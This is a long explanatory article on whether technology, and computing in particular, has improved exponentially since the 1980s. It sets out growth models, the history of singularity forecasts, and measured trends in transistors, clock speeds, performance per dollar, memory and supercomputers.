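# Has technological progress been exponential since the 1980s? The measured trends, the forecasts and the dispute over the singularity

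## What does it mean to say that technology grows exponentially, and who says it?

Since the 1980s, some science fiction writers and futurists have held that technology improves exponentially and that this will lead to a technological singularity, a point at which technology changes faster than people can follow or predict, usually because artificial intelligence (AI) has surpassed human intelligence. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, named the idea. The best-known dates for it come from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, who expects AI that can do everything a person can by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by then people will have multiplied their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines.

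Supporters and critics both tend to confuse three claims. The first is that some particular measure, such as the number of transistors on a chip, grows exponentially. The second is that technology as a whole does. The third is that growth is speeding up towards a singularity. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and telling them apart takes a little mathematics.

### Four kinds of growth

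Suppose that an index of some technology's performance stood at 1 in 1985, and let t be the number of years since then.

Linear growth adds the same amount every year: X(t) = 1 + bt. If b is 0.5, the index reaches 2 in 1987 and 21 in 2025.

A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor every year. If it starts at 1, its value after t years is X(t) = (1 + g)^t, where g is the annual growth rate, or equivalently X(t) = 2^(t/D), where D is the time it takes to double. An index that starts at 1 in 1985 and doubles every two years reaches about 1.05 million by 2025, after twenty doublings. At 3% a year, which is also exponential growth, the index doubles about every 23 years and reaches only 3.3 by 2025. Because the term covers both cases, saying that "technology grows exponentially" tells a listener very little without a rate.

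Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, K. Its formula is X(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt)), where r sets the early growth rate.

Hyperbolic growth, X(t) = C / (T − t), reaches infinity at a finite date, T years from the start. If C and T are both 40 and the start is 1985, the first doubling takes twenty years, the second ten and the third five, and infinitely many doublings occur before 2025. Hyperbolic growth is one kind of superexponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate rises over time.

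| Kind of growth | 1985 | 1995 | 2005 | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, adding 0.5 a year | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Exponential, 3% a year | 1 | 1.34 | 1.81 | 2.43 | 3.26 |
| Exponential, doubling every two years | 1 | 32 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |
| Logistic, same early doubling time, ceiling of 10,000 | 1 | 31.9 | 929 | 7,662 | 9,906 |
| Hyperbolic, infinite in 2025 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 | 4 | infinite |

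In 1995 the hyperbolic curve and the 3% exponential differ by less than 1%. An observer with ten years of data could not tell which curve would reach infinity in a finite time.

One equation links three of the four, and Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* uses it to sort theories of growth. The equation is X′ = gX^φ, where X is the stock of technology or knowledge, X′ is the rate at which it increases, and φ (phi) expresses how strongly the existing stock helps to produce more. Growth is linear if φ is 0, because the stock then makes no difference, and exponential if φ is 1. If φ is above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date, and a φ of 2 gives the hyperbolic curve in the table. That date may be remote, such as 333 years ahead when g is 3% and φ is 1.1. Sandberg takes the infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the model would take over before then.

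### Straight lines, knees and ceilings

On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives log X = t × log(1 + g), a straight line with slope log(1 + g). A straight line on such a chart therefore means a constant percentage growth rate, and the slope gives the rate. Both exponentials in the table appear as straight lines, one steep and one nearly flat. Linear growth gradually flattens, logistic growth is straight at first and then levels off, and hyperbolic growth curves upwards until it is vertical.

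An exponential curve has no "knee" where growth suddenly takes off, though Kurzweil often refers to one. In *Reinventing humanity*, he writes that exponential growth starts almost unnoticeably, "but beyond the knee of the curve it turns explosive". The curve's percentage growth is the same everywhere, and moving along it in time has the same effect as changing the scale of the vertical axis. If a quantity that doubles every two years is plotted on an ordinary chart from 1985 to 2005, the line stays in the bottom tenth until 1998, then shoots up. If the chart runs to 2025, the take-off moves to 2018, so the apparent knee depends on where the chart ends. People may still notice a technology only once it passes some threshold of usefulness, and Kurzweil's examples are of that sort (the internet went from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes unseen, then from 20 million to 80 million in full view). But the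 shape of the curve is not evidence for such a threshold, which needs a separate argument.

An exponential also never reaches infinity, because 2^(t/D) is finite for every finite t. Kurzweil (2001) accepts this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He describes the singularity as a nearly vertical phase that looks like a rupture only to people with present-day minds, while growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large".

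The logistic curve causes more trouble in practice because its early stretch is hard to tell from an exponential. The ratio of a logistic curve to the exponential with the same start and the same early growth rate is (K − X)/(K − X₀), where X₀ is the starting value. When the start is tiny beside the ceiling, this is very nearly 1 − X/K, so a logistic curve that has reached 10% of its ceiling is only 10% below the exponential. In the example, the index reaches 1,000, a tenth of its ceiling, early in 2005, less than four months after the pure exponential does. An error of 10% in the data would hide the gap. Six years later the logistic curve is at half the exponential, and by 2025 it is at about 1% of it. A forecaster with figures only up to 2005 would find that a ceiling of 10,000 and one of 10 million fit them almost equally well.

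Platt (1965) compared the rising indices of technical achievement with a colony of bacteria, which doubles every generation until it starts to exhaust its food, and argued that no such curve can go on indefinitely in any field. He must eventually be right about anything that takes up space or energy. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light gains room only as the cube of time, which any exponential eventually outgrows. The case is less clear for knowledge, since nobody knows how much there is to find out. The argument gives no date for the limit in either case, and a straight stretch on a logarithmic plot doesn't show when a ceiling will come, even to someone who expects one.

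### From trend curves to the singularity

Science fiction writers were drawing such curves well before the 1980s. According to the Heinlein Archive, Robert A. Heinlein wrote an essay of predictions for *Cosmopolitan* in 1949 and 1950, but the magazine rejected it. *Galaxy Science Fiction* published it as "Where to?" in February 1952. Heinlein predicted that the curve of human achievement would rise ever more steeply and, according to Black Gate's *Robert A. Heinlein Predicts the Future… of 2000!*, illustrated this with a graph that had no numbers on it.

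G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, plotted the top speed of human transport in a 1961 essay, excerpted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. His speeds were 4 miles an hour on foot, about 30 on horseback, 128 by train in 1905, 500 by aeroplane in the late 1930s, and twice the speed of sound in 1952. Each kind of vehicle improved quickly and then levelled off, but a new kind took over each time, so the combined curve kept steepening. Stine then replotted the curve on logarithmic paper, which was the right test because exponential growth appears there as a straight line. The curve still turned upwards. He concluded that speed was growing faster than exponentially and that manned vehicles would approach infinite speed by 1982. From other curves, he concluded that one person would command the energy output of the Sun by 1981 and that people born after 2000 would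 live for ever, barring accidents.

None of this happened, but by Stine's account, US Air Force officers had used the same speed curve in 1953 to predict orbital velocity for late 1957, which is when Sputnik reached orbit. The extrapolation was right over four years but badly wrong over twenty. Damien Broderick, who had just written a book in favour of the singularity idea, explained the failure in *STINE* (1997) by calling the curves idle lines linking "four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". Horses, trains and rockets share no mechanism that would make the next vehicle appear on schedule.

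The word "singularity" came from a mathematician, and in mathematics it means a point where an equation goes to infinity and stops giving useful answers. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam reports only that one sentence about the conversation.

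In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, since designing machines is one of those activities. Those machines could design still better ones, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century. His argument doesn't rely on past trends, so it could hold even if technology had improved linearly or hardly at all until the first such machine. It depends instead on whether machines get cleverer at least as fast as the remaining improvements get harder.

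Vinge applied von Neumann's word, "singularity", to Good's mechanism. He first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983; the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reproduces the passage. Writing partly as a novelist, he argued that if people were soon to build intelligences greater than their own, no author could write a believable story set more than a century ahead without including a nuclear war to slow things down. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* notes that his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) avoids this problem by keeping its characters in suspended animation while the rest of humanity apparently passes through the singularity and vanishes.

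Two years later, in *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to machines older than the chip and machines not yet built. He expected hardware fit for human-level AI before 2010. Moravec later worked out a model, which Sandberg reproduces, that shows how steady exponential growth could become hyperbolic. The model assumes that computer speed is an exponential function of knowledge. If a fixed number of human researchers adds knowledge at a constant rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, and speed follows a hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec came to think the assumed link between knowledge and speed was far too generous, although several weaker versions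 behaved the same way.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He used the steady trend in computer hardware only to estimate when machines would have the raw power of a brain. The runaway progress he expected afterwards comes from Good's loop. Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to be talking about ordinary progress, but Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

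Kurzweil started from the trend instead. He set out a general law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), expanded it in his 2001 essay, added the dates 2029 and 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and stood by them in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Since then, heads of AI companies have begun to use the word "singularity" too. In July 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", adding that it was all part of "one crazy exponential" without a decisive tipping point. In October Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun that year. Sandberg had already counted nine meanings of the term in the literature, from accelerating change to the limit of what anyone can predict, and found hardly anyone who believed in literally infinite progress.

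### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is his claim that technological change as a whole is exponential and that the rate of exponential growth also rises. He regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution and derives the law from two feedback loops he finds in both. First, people use the best methods of one stage to create the next, as engineers use computers to design computers, so the pace of improvement rises. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more money and effort into it, so the rate of exponential growth rises as well.

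Kurzweil accepts that every particular method has a ceiling. Each "paradigm", his term for a basic approach to a problem, follows an S-curve, as Moore's law does, and another takes over when it nears exhaustion. By his count the integrated circuit was the fifth paradigm in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. He also addresses the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as with rabbits in Australia. He replies that the process draws on its own growing stock of tools and on the variety of its surroundings, and that the physical limits of matter and energy will not constrain it in this century.

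Replacing old methods with new ones does not by itself produce exponential growth, however. Stine's vehicles replaced each other too. Suppose a new method arrives every ten years. If each has a ceiling 32 times as high as the last, the combined curve doubles every two years. If each raises the ceiling by the same fixed amount, the combined curve is linear. If the ceilings rise by the same factor but the new methods arrive at increasingly long intervals, growth slows. The law therefore holds only if new methods arrive on schedule and improve by a constant or rising factor, and the feedback loops would have to account for both.

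Kurzweil writes the loops as equations for computing. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, V = c₁W, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to power, W′ = c₂V. Together these give W′ = c₁c₂W, the exponential case with φ equal to 1. He then adds spending on computing, N, which itself grows exponentially, and makes W′ proportional to N × W, so the percentage growth rate of knowledge rises with N. He calls the result double exponential growth, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. The solution he prints amounts to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly than the actual solution to his equation. The curve he fits to twentieth-century machines implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and four months in 2100.

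Sandberg pointed out that there is no obvious reason for spending to grow independently of technology. If better technology made the economy richer and so raised spending, N would rise with W, the equation would become W′ ∝ W², and the curve would be hyperbolic. Whether the law leads to very fast growth or to infinity therefore depends on how spending grows, which Kurzweil assumes rather than derives. He knew of the choice, and in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge he found it hard to justify, in theory, knowledge growing at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than 1. His equations also include the optimistic assumption that a given amount of computing yields as much new knowledge late in the process as early on.

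Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, though no instrument measures a "year of progress". He assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, an estimate he took from the spacing of historic turning points. Adding up a hundred years at that pace gives about 14,800 years of progress, and he also assumes that the acceleration itself accelerates, which raises the total. With a doubling every twenty years the total would be about 900, and with no acceleration it would be 100. The 20,000 figure therefore restates the ten-year doubling in a more striking form and is only as good as the evidence for that doubling.

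### What would count against each claim

A claim about one measure is the easiest to refute. Somebody names the measure and the doubling time in advance, and the claim fails if the points on a logarithmic chart fall below the predicted line by more than the measurement error and stay there. The measure has to be named in advance because any technology can be measured in many ways. Kurzweil prefers computing speed per dollar to transistor counts because it captures more kinds of ingenuity, which is a reasonable argument. But a supporter who changes the measure after the old one has slowed down is making a new claim, and the original claim has still failed. Shrinking doubling times would also contradict strictly exponential growth, though few believers in the singularity would object to growth faster than exponential.

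The claim about technology as a whole is harder to make precise, because technology has no natural unit. Kurzweil writes that his law "applies to all of technology", but that people can measure it most precisely in information technologies. If the claim is read literally, a single mature technology that improves by small fixed amounts, or that has stopped improving and has no successor, is enough to refute it. A defender can say instead that technologies grow exponentially on average, but then needs a rule for weighing a faster chip against a better crop or a quicker train. Economists usually use total factor productivity as a proxy, which is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Steady growth of 1% a year in that measure would be exponential only in the minimal sense, and would count against Kurzweil's claim that the rate itself rises. The prediction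 that a new paradigm will follow a stalled one also needs a time limit, because otherwise no period of stagnation could refute it.

Stine and Kurzweil infer an approaching singularity from the trend, so their version requires doubling times to shrink across a broad range of measures. Steady or lengthening doubling times would be evidence against it. A straight line on a logarithmic chart means that the doubling time is constant, though people often present one as a sign that the singularity is near.

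This test can't refute the version that Good and Vinge hold, because that version needs no acceleration beforehand. Sandberg thinks that historical data can probably neither support nor dispute it. Even if machine ability rose only linearly from a low level, it could cross the fairly narrow range of human ability quite suddenly. Vinge said that if the singularity were not coming, he would expect hardware curves to begin to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers could not automate the design work that keeps them rising. He would also expect very powerful machines that never "wake up". A more direct test is to look at the pace of improvement once AI systems do a large share of the work of improving AI. Each round should then come sooner than the one before. Good's argument depends on this acceleration, so it would fail if machines came to match the best researchers and the pace stayed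 the same because every advance had made the next one correspondingly harder.

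## Has computing improved exponentially since the 1980s?

Whether computing has improved exponentially since the 1980s depends heavily on the measure and the dates. Most measures grew exponentially from the mid-1980s to the early 2000s, typically doubling every one to three years. Since then, the transistor count of the largest chips has kept doubling every two or three years, but an ordinary processor's speed on a single program has doubled only about every eight years, and clock speeds have hardly risen.

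### Transistors per chip and Moore's law

A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon that holds many of them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor and later cofounded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chips had roughly doubled every year since 1959. *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (Tuomi, 2002) explains Moore's reasoning. A chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so adding more lowered the cost of each one, until defects ruined too many chips. Better manufacturing raised the most economical number of components per chip from about 10 in 1962 to about 50 in 1965, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years and began counting components on the most complex chips instead of the most economical ones. The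 term "Moore's law" usually refers to this later version.

The number of transistors on Intel's processors doubled about twelve times between 1985 and 2010, or about once every 25 months. The 80386 of 1985 had 275,000 transistors and a Core i7 of 2010 had 1.17 billion, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis*, the opening chapter of a standard textbook (Hennessy, Patterson and Kozyrakis, 2026).

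Hennessy and colleagues conclude that Moore's law no longer holds. They compare the 2010 chip with Apple's M2 of 2022, which has 20 billion transistors, and calculate that the law would have given it 106 billion. But they projected thirteen years of growth instead of twelve. Twelve years gives 75 billion, so the M2 falls short by a factor of nearly four rather than five. Its count implies that the number of transistors doubled every 2.9 years from 2010 to 2022.

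But the M2 is a laptop chip, and Moore's revised version concerned the most complex chips on the market. Nvidia's largest graphics or AI chip had 3 billion transistors in 2010 and 80 billion in 2022, a doubling every two and a half years. Its B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, but they are split across two joined pieces of silicon, so each piece holds only 30% more than the 2022 chip. Growth has slowed on all these comparisons, but much less for the largest chips than for Apple's.

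### Dennard scaling and clock speed

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. The fastest processors ran at 16.7 megahertz (million ticks a second) in 1986 and at 3,200 in 2003, an increase of 36% a year. In 2022 the fastest processor still ran at 3,200, though it could reach 5,100 in short bursts until it became too warm. Thompson (2020) calculated that a "dream chip" on the old trend would have run at about 270,000 megahertz in 2018, while a real chip that year had six processors running at 4,000 megahertz.

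Clock speeds stalled because Dennard scaling ended. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, observed in 1974 that smaller transistors need proportionally less power. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it moves for a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4:

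- Twice as many transistors fit on the same area.
- Capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4, and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast.
- Power per transistor changes by a factor of (1/1.4) × (1/1.4²) × 1.4, which is about one half.

If a chip has twice as many transistors and each uses half as much power, the chip's total power use stays the same, even though it runs 40% faster. For about thirty years, chip designers got both more transistors and higher speed by shrinking the transistors.

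Chips can gain more and faster transistors without drawing more power only while the voltage keeps falling. Around 2004 it largely stopped falling, because circuits became unreliable at lower voltages. Small transistors also leak current when switched off. At a fixed voltage, the same shrink and speed-up leave power per transistor unchanged, so a chip with twice as many transistors draws twice the power, or 1.4 times as much if the clock speed does not increase. An 80386 used about 2 watts, while a recent server processor uses 270, which is close to the most that air can carry away from a chip about 2.5 centimetres across. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) named power as the principal reason for the slowdown in clock speeds.

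Shrinking a transistor doesn't require a lower voltage, so transistor counts could keep rising. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or "cores", on each chip, and in 2004 Intel cancelled its fast single-processor projects. But extra cores speed up a program only where its work can be split. By Amdahl's law, if a share s of the work must run in sequence, n cores reduce the running time to s + (1 − s)/n of the original. With s at 10%, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

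### Speed on a single program

Users care less about clock speed than about how long a program takes to run. The textbook's best-known chart shows how fast the leading processors ran a standard set of test programs, relative to the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from 1978. The growth rates below come from the textbook, and the doubling times are calculated from them.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
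|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 9% | 8.0 years |

Critics of exponential forecasts often quote a lower figure for the last period. The previous edition of Hennessy and Patterson's chapter *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* put the doubling time for speed at 20 years, or 3.5% growth a year. Thompson's slides similarly give 4% a year for 2015 to 2018. Those estimates covered only a few years, and later processors did better, so the new edition raised the rate to 9%. Even 9% may overstate the improvement in a single core, because since 2007 the fastest results have come from software that automatically spreads the test programs over several cores.

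If growth had continued at 52% a year, processors in 2022 would have been about 2,850 times as fast as in 2003, but they were only about 15 times as fast. Growth averaged 31% a year from 1986 to 2022, a rate that matches none of the periods within that span. A single straight line through the chart would suggest steady exponential growth and hide the most important change, the slowdown after 2003.

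During the boom, better chip manufacturing accounted for performance growth of about 35% a year, according to Hennessy and colleagues. The rest came from design improvements, such as starting several instructions at once and keeping frequently used data in fast memory on the chip. By 2003 these had made processors 7.5 times as fast as manufacturing alone would have. Both sources then weakened at about the same time, because designers had found most of the instructions that could usefully overlap and Dennard scaling had ended. Kurzweil argues that a new method takes over when an old one nears its ceiling. Multiple cores did take over at that point, but on this measure performance then improved much more slowly than before.

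### Computation per dollar and per unit of energy

Kurzweil prefers computing speed per dollar to transistor counts, so speed per dollar is the fairest test of his version of the claim. For ordinary processors, Thompson gives annual improvements of 48% from 1994 to 2004, 29% from 2004 to 2008 and 8% from 2008 to 2013. At those rates, it doubles every 1.8, 2.7 and 9 years, respectively.

The textbook opens with a comparison that makes progress look faster. In the earlier edition, Hennessy and Patterson wrote that a phone costing less than $500 matched the world's fastest computer of 1993, which had cost $50 million. In the new edition, an $800 phone matches the fastest machine bought in 2000 for over $100 million. Each comparison implies that performance per dollar doubled roughly every year and a half. But the buyer of a record-breaking supercomputer always pays far more per calculation than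 the buyer of a mass-produced device, so some of the gain reflects a price difference between the two markets that already existed in 1993.

Energy efficiency gains slowed for the same reason that clock speed gains did. The energy of one switching operation is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Shrinking a transistor's dimensions by the square root of 2, or about 1.4, cuts this energy by a factor of 2.8 if the voltage falls too, but only by 1.4 if it doesn't. Measured gains have been similar. A keynote speaker quoted by insideHPC said that performance per watt used to improve 2.8-fold with each generation of chips, but has improved only about 1.3-fold per generation since Dennard scaling ended. If a generation takes two years, the doubling time went from 16 months to more than five years. *The Future of Microprocessors*, an article that looked back on a 1,000-fold gain in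 processor performance over 20 years, called energy efficiency the "new fundamental limiter".

AI chips have done better because they do a narrower job. Compared with adding two 8-bit whole numbers, a general processor uses about 50 times as much energy to add two 32-bit numbers with fractional parts, and nearly 200,000 times as much to fetch a 32-bit number from main memory. Neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, can work with imprecise numbers and use the same data repeatedly. A chip designed only for them can save most of that energy and hold 10 to 1,000 times as many small arithmetic units. Some of this gain can't be repeated, because each step from 32-bit to 16-bit to 8-bit numbers saves energy but few such steps are left.

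The slowdown in ordinary processors also made specialised chips worth building. These chips are expensive to design, and general processors used to catch up with them quickly. Thompson estimates that when general processors improved by 48% a year, a chip twice as fast at its particular task had to sell about a million copies to pay off. With general processors improving by 8% a year, it has to sell only 81,000.

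By Nvidia's specifications, its V100 chip of 2017 performed 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the B200 of 2024 performs about 2,250 trillion. That is an 18-fold gain in seven years, or a doubling every 20 months. The B200 also uses about 1,000 watts, however, where the V100 used 300, so performance per watt doubled only every 2.9 years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, looked at many more chips in 2024 and estimated that AI chips were improving by about 40% a year per watt and 30% a year per dollar. Those rates mean doublings every 2.1 and 2.6 years. Performance per dollar is thus growing exponentially again, well above the 8% that Thompson found for ordinary processors but below the 48% of the 1990s. (The computing used to train AI has grown far faster than this because developers buy many more chips.)

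### Memory and storage

The capacity of DRAM chips, which make up a computer's main memory, used to quadruple every three years. The 8-gigabit chip was on sale in 2014, the 16-gigabit chip in 2019 and the 24-gigabit chip in 2023. Hennessy and colleagues expect the step from 8 to 32 gigabits to take at least ten years, which would lengthen the doubling time from 18 months to at least five years.

The decline in DRAM prices slowed earlier. Tuomi reports a price index for memory chips that fell by 41% a year in the late 1970s, by 37% in the early 1980s, and by about 19% from 1986 to 1996. Prices halve in 16 months at the first rate and in more than three years at the last.

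In the last months of 2025 the trend reversed. Memory makers were moving production to the stacked memory that AI chips use, and ordinary DRAM prices more than doubled, then rose further in early 2026. A doubling in price cancels more than three years of progress at the pace of the 1990s. Hennessy and colleagues note that DRAM prices track costs closely except in times of shortage or glut, so the rise doesn't show that memory has become harder to make. Even so, the price buyers paid no longer followed the exponential trend.

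Hard disks have the most erratic record. Storage density grew by about 30% a year before 1990, then by 60%, and by 100% from 1996. This growth was superexponential, and a forecaster in 2000 might well have extrapolated it. Growth then slowed to about 40% a year between 2004 and 2011, and to less than 5% a year over the past decade, a doubling time of at least 14 years. Flash memory, which stores data in phones and increasingly in servers, has partly replaced disks, and its capacity per chip has recently grown by 50% to 60% a year. Kurzweil's account of one method taking over from another fits flash memory better than it fits processor cores, although disks still cost several times less per bit than flash.

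Memory response times have improved much more slowly than data rates. The time a DRAM chip takes to respond fell from 225 nanoseconds in 1980 to 46 in 2021, about a fivefold gain, or a halving every 18 years. Over the same period, the rate at which memory modules deliver data rose nearly 4,000-fold. Disks respond more slowly than they did in 2003 because the largest ones now spin at half the speed.

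### The largest machines and the world's total

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a large set of linear equations. The leading machine performed 59.7 billion operations a second in June 1993, 33.9 quadrillion in June 2013 and 1.74 quintillion in November 2024. Over the first twenty years the record doubled about every 13 months, faster than any chip improved, because builders also used more processors. Since 2013 it has doubled about every 24 months. Starting in 2013 exaggerates the slowdown somewhat, because that year's leader, China's Tianhe-2, was far ahead of its rivals. But measured from 2008, when the record was one quadrillion, the doubling time is still 18 months.

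In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011) measured the world's computing capacity from 1986 to 2007. They estimated the number and performance of devices in use across 60 analogue and digital technologies and added up the results.

| Capacity per person, 1986–2007 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
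| Application-specific computing, such as graphics cards and controllers | 14 months | 81% |
| General-purpose computing | 18 months | 59% |
| Two-way telecommunications | 34 months | 28% |
| Storage | 40 months | 23% |

These are high rates over two decades, and they cover the whole stock of machines rather than only the best ones. They combine faster computers with wider ownership. If each computer doubles in speed and twice as many people own one, capacity per person quadruples. Computers were rare in 1986 and common in rich countries by 2007, and ownership can't keep doubling for long. The figures support the view that people's computing power grew exponentially in that period, but they overstate how fast the technology itself improved. They also end in 2007, too early to show most of the slowdown in ordinary processors.

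### Was Moore's law ever true?

In 2002, before any of this slowdown was obvious, Tuomi, a Finnish computer scientist, argued that Moore's law had no end in sight because "it never was valid". Part of his argument was that people kept changing the law. Moore first gave a doubling time of one year, then two. By the 1980s people were saying 18 months, which Moore said he had never given for transistors. The quantity being measured also changed, from components on a chip to processor performance, then to the power of a whole computer, and finally to the price of computing. Over forty years, doubling every year produces about 100 million times as much growth as doubling every three years, so a law that allows both rates predicts very little.

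Tuomi also found the evidence selective. In 1975 Moore cited as proof of his 65,000-component prediction a memory device that stored 16,384 bits and soon went out of production. People who draw the chart can also choose which date to use for each chip. The 16-kilobit memory chip went on sale in 1976 but reached its highest sales around 1983, so its point on the chart can move by seven years to fit different trend lines. In 1998 Intel raised the transistor count of its Celeron processor from 7.5 million to 19 million within months, just by adding memory to the same piece of silicon. When Tuomi plotted Intel's whole range, he found doubling times of 22 months in the 1970s, 33 months from the 80386 onwards and 54 months for the Pentium families up to the Pentium II.

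Tuomi was right about the 18-month version. Starting from the 2,250 transistors on Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, it predicts about 1.4 billion more than the 42 million on a Pentium 4 in 2000. But Moore's own two-year version fits the same figures well, since the count doubled 14.2 times, or once every 24.5 months. Tuomi describes this as a shortfall of 10 million transistors. After a nearly 19,000-fold increase, that means the Pentium 4 was only about seven months behind Moore's schedule. Growth came in slow stretches followed by jumps, but the long-run rate was very close to Moore's.

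His case against the price version contains a more important arithmetic error. He cites quality-adjusted price indices for personal computers and converts the annual falls into the time a price takes to halve.

| Period and index | Fall per year | Halving time given by Tuomi | Correct halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989, Berndt and colleagues | 18% | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994, Berndt and colleagues | 34% | 28 months | 20 months |
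| 1994–1999, Berndt and colleagues | 41% | 24 months | 16 months |
| 1995–2000, Pakes | 17% | 53 months | 45 months |

Tuomi's figures show how long a price *rising* by those percentages would take to double. A price that falls by 41% a year halves in 16 months. So on one of his own indices, computing in the late 1990s got cheaper faster than the popular version of Moore's law required, while on the other it got cheaper far more slowly. The two indices cover almost the same years, yet their halving times differ nearly threefold. This supports Tuomi's more modest point that nobody had settled how to measure the price of computing.

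Kurzweil replied in an essay called *Exponential Growth: An Illusion*, and Tuomi wrote a rejoinder. Kurzweil treats Moore's law as only one paradigm among several, and his own curve of computing speed per dollar covers a century of machines that worked in quite different ways. On that scale, the uneven spacing of Intel's processors matters little, and the growth Tuomi documents is still exponential in any ordinary sense. This answers the claim that the exponential was a myth, but it doesn't support the faster rates that people had attributed to Moore. Tuomi's warning about changing the measure also applies to Kurzweil's choice of speed per dollar.

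Kurzweil's stronger claim is that the rate of growth itself rises. If so, doubling times should have kept shrinking from the 14 months his curve gives for 2000. Instead, they lengthened for ordinary processors after 2004, and the AI chips that have since improved fastest have taken more than two years to double their performance per dollar.

Mollick (2006) also thought that the praise for Moore's law did not fit its actual performance. He added that chip companies used the law to set their production goals, which helped make it come true. Tuomi doubted that it had steered the industry. If it did, the straight line was partly a schedule that companies met by spending ever more on research, and the trend could fail when they could no longer afford to.

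### Was the growth faster than exponential?

Computing has accelerated over a century or more. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the Yale economist William Nordhaus compared the cost and speed of calculation from clerks working by hand to modern machines. He estimated that performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. He found that the improvement was very uneven, with "a major break in the trend around World War II", when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones.

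Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested statistically for acceleration. They used six series assembled by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, which measure data storage per unit of volume, transmission speed, calculation speed, and a per-dollar version of each. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The technologies covered range from punched cards and mechanical calculators to magnetic disks and integrated circuits. Each series includes only record-setting machines, so it tracks the best performance available at the time.

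Nagy and colleagues fitted a curve that includes exponential growth as a special case:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, t is time, α and β set the starting level and the pace, and λ (lambda) sets the shape. As λ approaches 0, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. The doubling time at time t is roughly ln 2 × (1 + λ(α + βt))/β. If λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, so the growth is hyperbolic. The model also accounted for the similarity between successive records, because treating them as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

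In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, so the team rejected simple exponential growth. The curves imply dates when performance would become infinite, but the margins of error were too wide for those dates to be meaningful.

The team also fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a pair of ordinary exponentials with a single change of rate. After a penalty for the number of adjustable parameters, the pair scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four, but the differences were too small to choose between the curves. The curves have different implications for the period since the 1980s. If the hyperbola is right, doubling times were still shrinking in 2000. The pair of exponentials would instead mean that growth accelerated only once and, if that happened around the Second World War, as Nordhaus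 thought, had been steady ever since.

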